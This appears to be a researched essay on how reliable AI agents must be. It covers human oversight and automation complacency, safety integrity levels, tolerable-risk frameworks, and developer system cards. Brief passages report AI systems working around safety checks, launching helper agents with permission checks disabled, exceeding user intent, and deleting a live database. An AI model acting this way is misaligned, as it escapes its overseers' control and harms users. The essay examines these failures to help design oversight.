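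Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test called READY, in which two systems working alone were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. In an office with 10,000 tasks a month, the first system would need 960 more reviews each month than the second.

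The Princeton researchers asked agents for their confidence after each task. That is early enough to hold back a draft report but too late to prevent the deletion of a database. To prevent that kind of harm, an agent that is unsure has to stop before the irreversible step.

### Why a mostly reliable system is hard to supervise

Many organizations depend on people to catch failures that an AI system's own warnings miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

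Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is working. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can stay alert for a rare event for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down instrument readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

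Operators who only watch also lose the skills they need to take over. They will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary operation. They also need to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to a sudden failure has no such time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most operator training.

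Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" says that "automatic systems should fail obviously". This advice is hard to follow with language models, whose wrong answers are often as fluent as their right ones. The paper also notes that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people notice an automatic system's failures. Forty people used a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants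 with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing the system's misses than those with an alternating rate.

This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that better automation makes people careless. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they showed no complacency and noticed failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. Someone who only checks may therefore do much better than someone who checks between other jobs, though 30-minute sessions can't show whether this would last a whole working day.

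Human-factors researchers combined 18 later experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of what happens as automation takes over more of a task. They ranked the levels of automation in each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In six experiments, automation progressed from analyzing information to choosing or carrying out actions, as AI agents do. The correlations in those experiments were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, but only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. These results concern how much the automation did, not how often it was right, so they support Bainbridge's point about noticing failures less directly than her point about taking over.

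People may keep using unreliable automation when they would do better alone. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that aids below about 70% reliability were worse than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…* puts the threshold at about 75% and notes that people may continue to depend on an aid below that level. The 70% figure is an average from laboratory tasks and marks the point at which an aid begins to help, not a safe level of reliability.

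By contrast, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI agents with 60% to 70% accuracy should not be dismissed as unsafe, because a person and an AI working together fail only if both miss the same hazard. If a person misses 10% of hazards and an AI independently misses 35%, together they miss only 3.5%. But this calculation assumes that the person looks as carefully as they would without the AI and acts on its correct warnings. The paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on how people respond to the AI, and the pooled experiments suggest that aids this unreliable often do not help.

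### Experiments with people checking AI

The most direct test of whether better AI makes people less careful comes from a 2022 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a management researcher. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI. They also spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

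In medicine, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
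|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table has no figures for unaided readings, so some of this gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, with 223 health professionals, that did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below it. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations of the AI's reasoning do not consistently help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

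Programmers can run code to check it, but they also miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a defect that the tests did not catch in the other two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the tests covered only basic functions.

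Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made some extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but a targeted check produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and in five of those the participant didn't recognize what the evidence meant. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

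Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indication than their confidence of whether they had caught a defect, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

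One result resembles the complacency in the flight simulator. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people had the second sequence of tasks.

Vigilance did not decline over the session as a whole. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They checked about as often in both rounds, but their checks were better targeted in the second. Feedback may explain much of the improvement, though practice could also have contributed. In ordinary work, people may never learn that they missed a failure.

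*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, also found no sign that doctors were copying AI output. A classification test could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot from the notes of those who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's text. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison involved no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong statement.

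### When a better system lets more failures through

Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and a checker catches 90% of the failures. Uncaught failures then affect 1% of tasks. An update lowers the failure rate to 2%, but the checker grows less careful, like the reader of the e-mail drafts in the earlier example, and catches only 40%. Uncaught failures rise to 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2% of tasks. Other catch rates would give different results:

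| Failures caught after the update | Tasks with an uncaught failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

The update therefore makes matters worse only if the catch rate falls below 50%. If the update had cut the failure rate below 1%, the office would have been better off even without a checker.

The catch rate can fall even when the checker is as careful as before. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, the old version produced 80 obvious failures and 20 subtle ones, and the checker caught all of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones. If an update removed only the obvious failures, the same checking would catch 50% of failures instead of 90%, and ten would still get through. In the main example, the number of missed failures rises from ten to twelve. If that update removed failures without adding new ones, the checker must be missing some that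 they would have caught before.

Ordinary records can't show whether a real office behaves like this, because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed. A manager could have an independent expert recheck a random sample of accepted work. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, the expert would have to recheck about 43,000 tasks for each version. It takes much less effort to plant known failures in the checkers' work and remove any they miss before those do harm. With 50 planted failures for each version, the manager could easily tell a 90% catch rate from a 40% one.

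The manager should assign checkers to the two versions at random and give both groups the same planted failures, preferably copies of real ones. If checkers with the better version catch fewer of these failures and spend less time on each task, the office has the problem in the example. If they catch just as many, the update has not made them less careful. The planted failures must be rare, since Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate would make operators distrust the system. Planting 50 failures in 10,000 tasks would raise a 2% failure rate to 2.5%.

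Checkers may also fail to notice when an update makes a system less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyzes an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability could fall by 5% or 10% without warning. Even someone who spots every error would find such a drop hard to detect at first. If an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 80%, it makes four errors in 20 trials on average instead of two, but an unchanged aid would still make four or more errors in 13% of 20-trial sets.

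### Human reliability analysis for people advised by AI

HRA specialists have begun to work out how to model a person who acts on AI advice. A web page on nuclear control rooms, *Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes three new human failure events: following wrong advice, rejecting right advice, and failing to notice that the AI has invented a fact. If a rejection always reverses the decision, the first two combine as follows:

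**wrong decisions = (advice wrong × person follows it) + (advice right × person rejects it)**

Suppose an AI's advice is wrong 2% of the time, and the person using it follows 60% of the wrong advice and rejects 3% of the right advice. The person then makes a wrong decision by following wrong advice in 1.2% of cases and by rejecting right advice in 2.9%. A manager who checks the person's judgment only by planting errors in the advice would miss the second, more common kind of mistake.

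Experiments suggest that people leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, while others may never have asked the questions that would have produced it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people had an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it made misses and false alarms equally often. They still performed poorly, and they used the aid's judgments much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's.

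Failing to notice an invented fact is often one way of following wrong advice, so analysts must avoid counting it twice. It deserves separate attention because readers have little reason to look for errors in a fluent, well-organized answer. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked people to evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-written answers as credible.

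Existing HRA methods could accommodate AI advice in different ways. According to the nuclear web page, ATHEANA is best at finding situations where the advice makes a harmful action look correct, while the teamwork part of IDHEAS-ECA is the most natural place to model human-AI interaction. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) suggests that analysts could include AI under existing factors such as ergonomics, complexity or training. In SPAR-H, an analyst might treat wrong advice as a misleading instrument, which would raise the probability of a wrong diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.5. But the multiplier behind that figure was designed for ordinary instruments, and Skogstad and colleagues caution that values in existing methods were not set with AI in mind.

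They also warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about operators who rarely act but must take control in an emergency. Operators' trust in the system may grow gradually while their skills decline, so an estimate made when the AI is introduced could be much too low a few years later.

Some failures begin with the design of the AI. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from the consultancy Human Reliability, describes intensive care nurses who sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, but experienced nurses judged that, for low-risk drugs, it was safer than waiting. An AI system designed around the formal rules might block the practice and lead nurses to a more dangerous workaround. The article therefore recommends studying how people actually do the work before analyzing how they might fail with AI.

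According to the nuclear web page, no data exist on how often operators err when a language model advises them in a nuclear setting, so all current values are illustrative. Figures from other fields are a poor substitute because they vary widely by task and come from studies in which errors were frequent. The programmers failed to fix 61% of silent defects overall, but this ranged from 25% to 92% depending on the task. They met silent defects in a third of their tasks, and the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the 40 later mammograms. An operator who receives wrong advice once a year might be much less likely to notice it. Simulator studies of AI advice would therefore need to vary how often the advice is wrong, as well as count how often people follow it.

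## What failure rate is acceptable for which use

The expected-harm relation also works in reverse. Someone who knows how often they will use a system, how often its failures go unnoticed and what an unnoticed failure costs can solve for the failure rate:

**tolerable failure rate = tolerable harm / (number of uses × probability that a failure goes unnoticed × harm per unnoticed failure)**

Three of the quantities on the right are estimates, but tolerable harm is something people have to decide. Engineers in dangerous industries have been working out how to make that decision since at least the 1960s.

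### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as one that closes a feed valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). In *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) compares a level to the snow load a roof must bear, which depends on where the house stands.

Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, shows how to get from harm to a level. Brown worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The analyst estimates how often the accident would happen without the safety system, and decides how often it may happen. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, and

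**probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency / frequency without the system**

Suppose the pressure gets too high once in five years, and the company will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. The system may then fail on 0.0001 / 0.2 of demands, or 1 in 2,000, which means level 3:

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
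| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The per-demand bands come from Brown, and the per-hour bands come from the equipment maker PR electronics. The per-demand column is for systems that have to act no more than once a year, according to HSE, and the per-hour column is for systems that act more often or all the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two columns roughly agree for a system with one demand a year. At the least strict end of level 4, both allow about one failure in 10,000 years.

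Most AI agents belong in the second column. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 fails about 36 times a year, or once every 240 hours. If those failures are dangerous, that is about 400 times the maximum rate for even level 1, although 1 failure in 10,000 requests might seem to be at the edge of level 4.

Secondary accounts often get these bands wrong. For example, Rabanser and colleagues define level 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too strict, and they leave out the unit.

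A level also determines how much backup equipment a system needs and how rigorously engineers must develop its software. But the standard leaves the tolerable risk open, and Lundteigen explains that authorities, companies or society at large set it, depending on the industry.

Sometimes the safety system includes a person who must respond to an alarm. HSE's guidance typically assumes that this person fails 1 time in 10, or at best 1 time in 100 if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. By the same convention, a company that relied on one employee to stop an AI system's dangerous actions could usually claim only a tenfold reduction in risk.

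### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets limits per flight hour, and makes them stricter as the consequences get worse. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these approximate maximums for airliners:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
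| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Checking that total for every combination of faults was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, one per billion flight hours.

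The limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the whole airplane. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but the original reasoning allowed a hundred times as many across the whole airplane. The FAA adds that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

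Two other FAA rules matter at least as much as the number. The first is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The Replit agent's set-up broke this rule, since one bad command was enough to delete the live database. Under the second, the FAA accepts evidence of how carefully engineers specified, built and checked software that is too complex to test exhaustively, and it expects more care where a failure would do more harm. Aircraft software can therefore be approved without the million years of testing that Butler and Finelli calculated. AI developers would find the second rule harder to follow, because a language model's behavior comes from training and engineers have no complete list of requirements to check it against.

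### Tolerable risk and reasonable precautions

Britain's approach starts with the risk to each person per year. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He argued that evaluations of risk should rest on public opinion, and that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries.

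It divides risks into three regions. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable. The consultancy Risktec lists the values that hazardous industries generally use for a person's chance of dying from an activity in one year:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

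In between, a company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It has to take any further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that this lets the regulator set goals instead of prescribing methods. The rule still applies after a system meets the upper limit, so if an AI agent's failure rate is tolerable but a cheap confirmation step would prevent half the remaining failures, the company should add it.

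An organization can make almost any risk look acceptable by dividing it into small enough parts. *Safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to add together all the faults that need the same protection. It also limits any one class of accident affecting the public to about a tenth of the total permitted frequency. A company with twenty AI agents could make the same mistake by assessing each one separately.

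People deciding whether to use an AI system could choose from at least four rules. They could set a fixed limit on failures, require the system to do at least as well as the people it replaces, ask whether its benefits outweigh its harms, or reduce supervision in stages as its record grows.

### A fixed limit

The Princeton researchers give the clearest example of a fixed limit. They think a 90% success rate may be enough for an assistant but not for an unattended agent. They point out that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because people review the output. For high-stakes autonomous work, they call for "three to five nines", or 99.9% to 99.999%.

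In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues describe this range as the accuracy at which the unpredictability of the remaining failures would stop mattering. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, instead describes it as the reliability that autonomous systems will probably need where failures could damage critical infrastructure or cause catastrophic harm. The submission adds that no agent was close to that level at the time.

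Neither document derives the range from an estimate of harm, and the range is wide. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would fail on average once a day at 99.9% reliability, and once every hundred days at 99.999%.

The researchers don't expect agents to get there soon. They note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Going from 90% to 99.9% takes two such reductions, and going from 90% to 99.999% takes four.

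The acceptable failure rate should depend on whether somebody will catch an error in time or be able to undo it afterwards, so a limit based only on whether a person reviews the output will be wrong for many uses. An unattended agent that sorts family photographs could be reliable enough at 90% accuracy, because its owner can move a misplaced picture at any time. An assistant that is right 99% of the time might still be too unreliable to suggest chemotherapy doses if the doctor cannot easily spot the other 1%. The submission to NIST partly supports this view, since it calls rollback and undo mechanisms especially important where no person checks an agent's actions first.

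Defenders of fixed limits can answer that each use should have its own limit, based on the harm it could do, as in IEC 61508. It would still be hard to show that a system meets a strict limit. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system in a nuclear plant. Without a robust justification, inspectors should accept no claim better than about 3 failures in 10. The strictest figure in the Princeton range, 1 failure in 100,000 tasks, is ten times stricter than ONR's best case, which is for conventional software.

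Nuclear engineers keep the limit for the plant but avoid relying on one computer to meet it. For the most important safety functions, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects that if a plant has two different safety systems, at most one will be computer-based. Similarly, an AI agent that makes payments could have a spending cap in the bank's own software, which the agent can't change. The agent would fail just as often, but the cap would limit how much money a failure could lose.

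*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) criticizes how industry uses numerical targets. One way to misapply a target is to use a number without its unit, as in the level 4 example.

### At least as good as the people replaced

The best argument for accepting failure rates well above the Princeton range is that people may do the same task worse. If an insurance office's staff make mistakes on 5% of claims and an agent makes equally serious ones on 3%, insisting on 99.9% reliability would keep the worse system in place. People often do poorly at such tasks. HSE, for example, assumes that operators fail 1 time in 10.

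Waymo's driverless cars have the kind of record this rule requires. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

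The freeway incident is consistent with the crash record, but it shows what a comparison of averages can miss. Few human drivers would try to pass a police roadblock, so the human crash rate is a poor measure of how dangerous that behavior is. Human drivers also make their mistakes mostly one at a time, while cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure. A fleet could therefore have an excellent average until many of its cars fail together.

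The average is also better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If the cars drove 270 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on their rate by the 3/n rule would still be about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That would only just suggest that they were no more prone to fatal crashes than human drivers.

Supporters of the rule can reply that the comparison should be made separately for each setting and severity level, with an extra limit on failures that people rarely cause. California's decision had much the same effect, since it restricted the cars where they had failed in a new way and left them running where their record was good.

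The rule also requires measuring how well people do the job and choosing which people to compare the system with. A system that beats the average driver may not beat a sober and attentive one. In work that nobody has been doing, such as answering patients' questions at three in the morning, there is no human failure rate to match.

### Benefits that outweigh harms

An AI's benefits can be weighed against its harms even when there is no human performance to compare it with. Suppose a clinic can't afford staff to call patients who miss appointments, so an AI agent makes the calls. In a year it prevents 40 patients from missing a treatment they need, but its wrong advice leads 10 others to skip one. If the treatments matter equally, the patients as a group are better off by 30 treatments.

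However, the 10 patients are not the same people as the 40, and nobody asked them to accept the risk. A large enough total benefit could justify a very high risk to a few people. The estimate may also come from a company that profits if it is favorable.

HSE's three regions address the first problem by capping the risk to any one person before weighing the benefits. Below the cap, benefits can justify a risk, but the company still has to take reasonably practicable precautions. If the clinic could prevent half the wrong advice by having the agent read from an approved script, a net gain of 30 treatments would not excuse it from doing so. Publishing the estimate would help with the other problem, because outsiders could challenge it. Layfield wanted HSE to publish its guidelines partly so that the public and Parliament could express an opinion on them.

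### Autonomy in stages

A pilot program in Utah applies the fourth rule. In October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments to patients who had not seen a doctor (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve each prescription. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

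By the 3/n rule, if there are no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is 3%. If there are still none after 500 patients, it is 0.6%. A system that made a serious error for 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of reaching the final stage without making one.

After that, errors become harder to find. Suppose the system writes 500 prescriptions a week and physicians check 20 of them. At the same error rate, it would make one serious error every two weeks, but the physicians would see one only about once a year, even if they caught every error in the prescriptions they checked. They might also miss some, because people tend to check less carefully when a system seems to work.

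Reducing supervision in stages can't by itself protect patients from rare and severe errors, because these are likely to appear only after most of the supervision has ended. Utah's pilot also protects patients by limiting the system to a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For such treatments, an upper bound of 0.6% may be good enough. Utah also lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A long list needs more evidence, because a good record with one drug doesn't help much in predicting errors with another.

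Unlike the other rules, staged autonomy limits how many people a bad system can harm at first and produces evidence from real use. But the stages in Becker's account depend on how many patients the system has treated, which doesn't measure how well it performs. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a restricted trial to normal use. A plan should also state which errors would send the system back a stage. Waymo took such a step back when it returned to city streets. A major change to the model should also be a reason to go back a stage.

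### Three uses, from harm to limit

All the figures in the following examples are hypothetical. They show how the same arithmetic leads to very different limits.

A software team gives a coding assistant 1,000 tasks a month. The team will accept losses of $10,000 a month from failures, about a quarter of what the assistant saves. Reviewers and automatic tests catch 90% of the failures. Each one they catch wastes $20 of a programmer's time, and each one they miss costs $500 to repair later.

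- Average cost of a failure: 0.90 × $20 + 0.10 × $500 = $68
- Tolerable failure rate: $10,000 / (1,000 × $68) = 15% of tasks

A success rate of 85% is therefore enough, which supports the Princeton view that an assistant can be useful at 90%. This result depends heavily on how many failures the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the average cost rises to $260 and the acceptable failure rate falls to about 4%.

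The assistant might also delete the live database. If the team will tolerate one deletion in 50 years, the limit at 12,000 tasks a year is one deletion per 600,000 tasks. Showing that the assistant meets this limit would take 1.8 million trials without a deletion. Denying the assistant access to the live database is much easier and leaves only the 15% limit to meet.

An online shop's agent decides 100,000 refund requests a year with no person involved. The shop will accept losing $50,000 a year to refunds it should not have paid. The average wrong refund is $100, and the shop recovers a fifth of the money, so it loses $80 each time.

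- Tolerable rate of wrong payments: $50,000 / (100,000 × $80) = 0.6% of requests

If the shop holds every refund for two days, and other checks stop nine out of ten wrong payments in that time, the average loss falls to $8 and the limit rises to about 6%. The delay cuts losses as much as making the agent ten times more accurate would, and it is probably much easier.

Wrong refusals need a separate limit because the customers lose the money. If the shop wants no more than 1 request in 1,000 to end in an uncorrected wrong refusal, and half of the wrongly refused customers appeal successfully to a person, the agent may wrongly refuse 1 in 500. If the shop let the agent approve refunds on its own but sent every refusal to an employee, the agent could wrongly refuse many more requests without hurting customers.

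These limits assume that customers don't try to exploit the agent. Princeton University's submission to NIST describes a hypothetical airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. At that rate, a customer with an invalid claim who can ask up to three times has a 94% chance of getting the money. The shop should therefore allow one decision per order and cap how much the agent can pay out per day.

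A third system renews prescriptions for 250,000 patients, four times a year each. Here the limit starts as a risk per patient per year, and the analyst has to convert it into a failure rate per renewal. Suppose pharmacists catch half of the wrong renewals, and 1 in 1,000 of those they miss is fatal. For the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million per year, the calculation is

**0.000001 / (4 × 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.0005, or 1 wrong renewal in 2,000**

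With a more dangerous drug, such as a strong blood thinner, 1 in 50 of the missed errors might be fatal:

| Patient's yearly risk of death from wrong renewals | Ordinary drug | Dangerous drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (highest tolerable) | 1 wrong renewal in 20 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 in 1 million (broadly acceptable) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

The bottom row corresponds to success rates of 99.95% and 99.9975%, both within the Princeton range of three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%). The refund agent also works unattended, but it needs a success rate of only about 94% to 99.4% when it pays out money. An unattended agent can therefore need three to five nines when the stakes are high, but not simply because it is unattended.

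The top row shows why a company should not treat the highest tolerable risk as a target. If all the patients took ordinary drugs and the system got 1 renewal in 20 wrong, about 25 of them would die each year. If it got 1 in 2,000 wrong, one would die every four years.

The company could also compare the system with doctors' offices. If those offices get 1 renewal in 500 wrong, a system with the same error rate would cause about one death a year. That is between HSE's two limits, so matching the offices would not be enough if the company could reasonably add another safeguard, such as an automatic check for dangerous drug combinations.

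Testing would take 6,000 renewals without an error for the ordinary drug and 120,000 for the dangerous one. The limit for the dangerous drug is also stricter than 1 in 10,000, which ONR considers the lowest failure rate that can be claimed for a single computer-based safety system. The company would do better to leave dangerous drugs to doctors, as Utah's acne pilot does by restricting its drug list. The company also has to add up the risks from all the drugs a patient takes. If it approved each drug separately at a risk of 1 in a million, a patient with five prescriptions could face five times the intended risk.

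The system could reduce wrong renewals by refusing when unsure, but a patient who runs out of heart medication may also die. The limit on failures therefore has to include harmful refusals, unless the system passes doubtful cases to a doctor who can respond before the patient's supply runs out.

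## Benchmark averages compared with reliability reporting

A company that can tolerate 1 wrong renewal in 2,000 still has to find a system that meets that limit. It will probably look first at a launch post or a system card (the testing report a developer publishes with a new model). Most performance figures in these documents are averages.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with what the model did during testing, such as solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and taking 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These results are strong evidence of capability, but the same description would be true of a model that succeeded once in fifty attempts.

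Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, is more informative. Most of the scores are averages over five runs, and for some benchmarks Anthropic adds further details:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error | Beyond the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work by typed command) | 66 | 10 or 15 | 1.6–2 points | Scores under two levels of safeguards |
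| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 70 | 10 or 12 | 3.5–4.5 points | Share of tasks solved nearly always or nearly never |
| FrontierSWE v2 (engineering projects) | 34 | 5 | Not given | Median, outright failures, top results |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks) | 113 | 5 | Not given | Valid solutions that the tests rejected |

None of these four entries gives the share of tasks that the model solved on every run. The closest is a remark that, on two thirds of the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, any given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. On FrontierSWE, Fable 5.1 failed outright in 5% of runs and scored above 0.8 out of 1 in 38%. A user can learn more about the range of likely results from those two figures than from the mean of 0.57.

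The standard errors published for Terminal-Bench 4.0 look too small for estimating success on new tasks. They match the usual formula for independent runs, which, at a 60.9% success rate, gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for 660 runs and about 1.6 for 990. But that formula doesn't account for differences between tasks. If these are as large as in the science benchmark, the standard error for new tasks of the same kind is around 4 points.

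Anthropic also reports some failures from its own use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety check or started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Such documents rarely include failure rates from real work. But the rate includes only failures that the monitoring caught, and an organization that generates a million outputs a day could still see up to a hundred cases in that time.

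OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes separate tests for accidental destruction of data, the kind of failure Replit's customer experienced, and for whether the model asks users to confirm its actions. OpenAI's summaries describe some results only in words, which a buyer can't use in the expected-harm formula. GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, although OpenAI writes that "absolute rates remain low". GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly less likely" to take destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions, according to OpenAI's safety overview.

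The settings also differ from test to test. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of use, and capability at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. Both choices are reasonable, but the capability score then describes a setting that most users don't use. Anthropic also runs its capability tests at maximum effort by default.

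### The case for averages

An average needs only one run per task, and anyone can calculate it without choosing weights or severity levels. It is also fairly reproducible. Anthropic compares its own results for two older models with those on the benchmarks' public leaderboards, which use fewer runs:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
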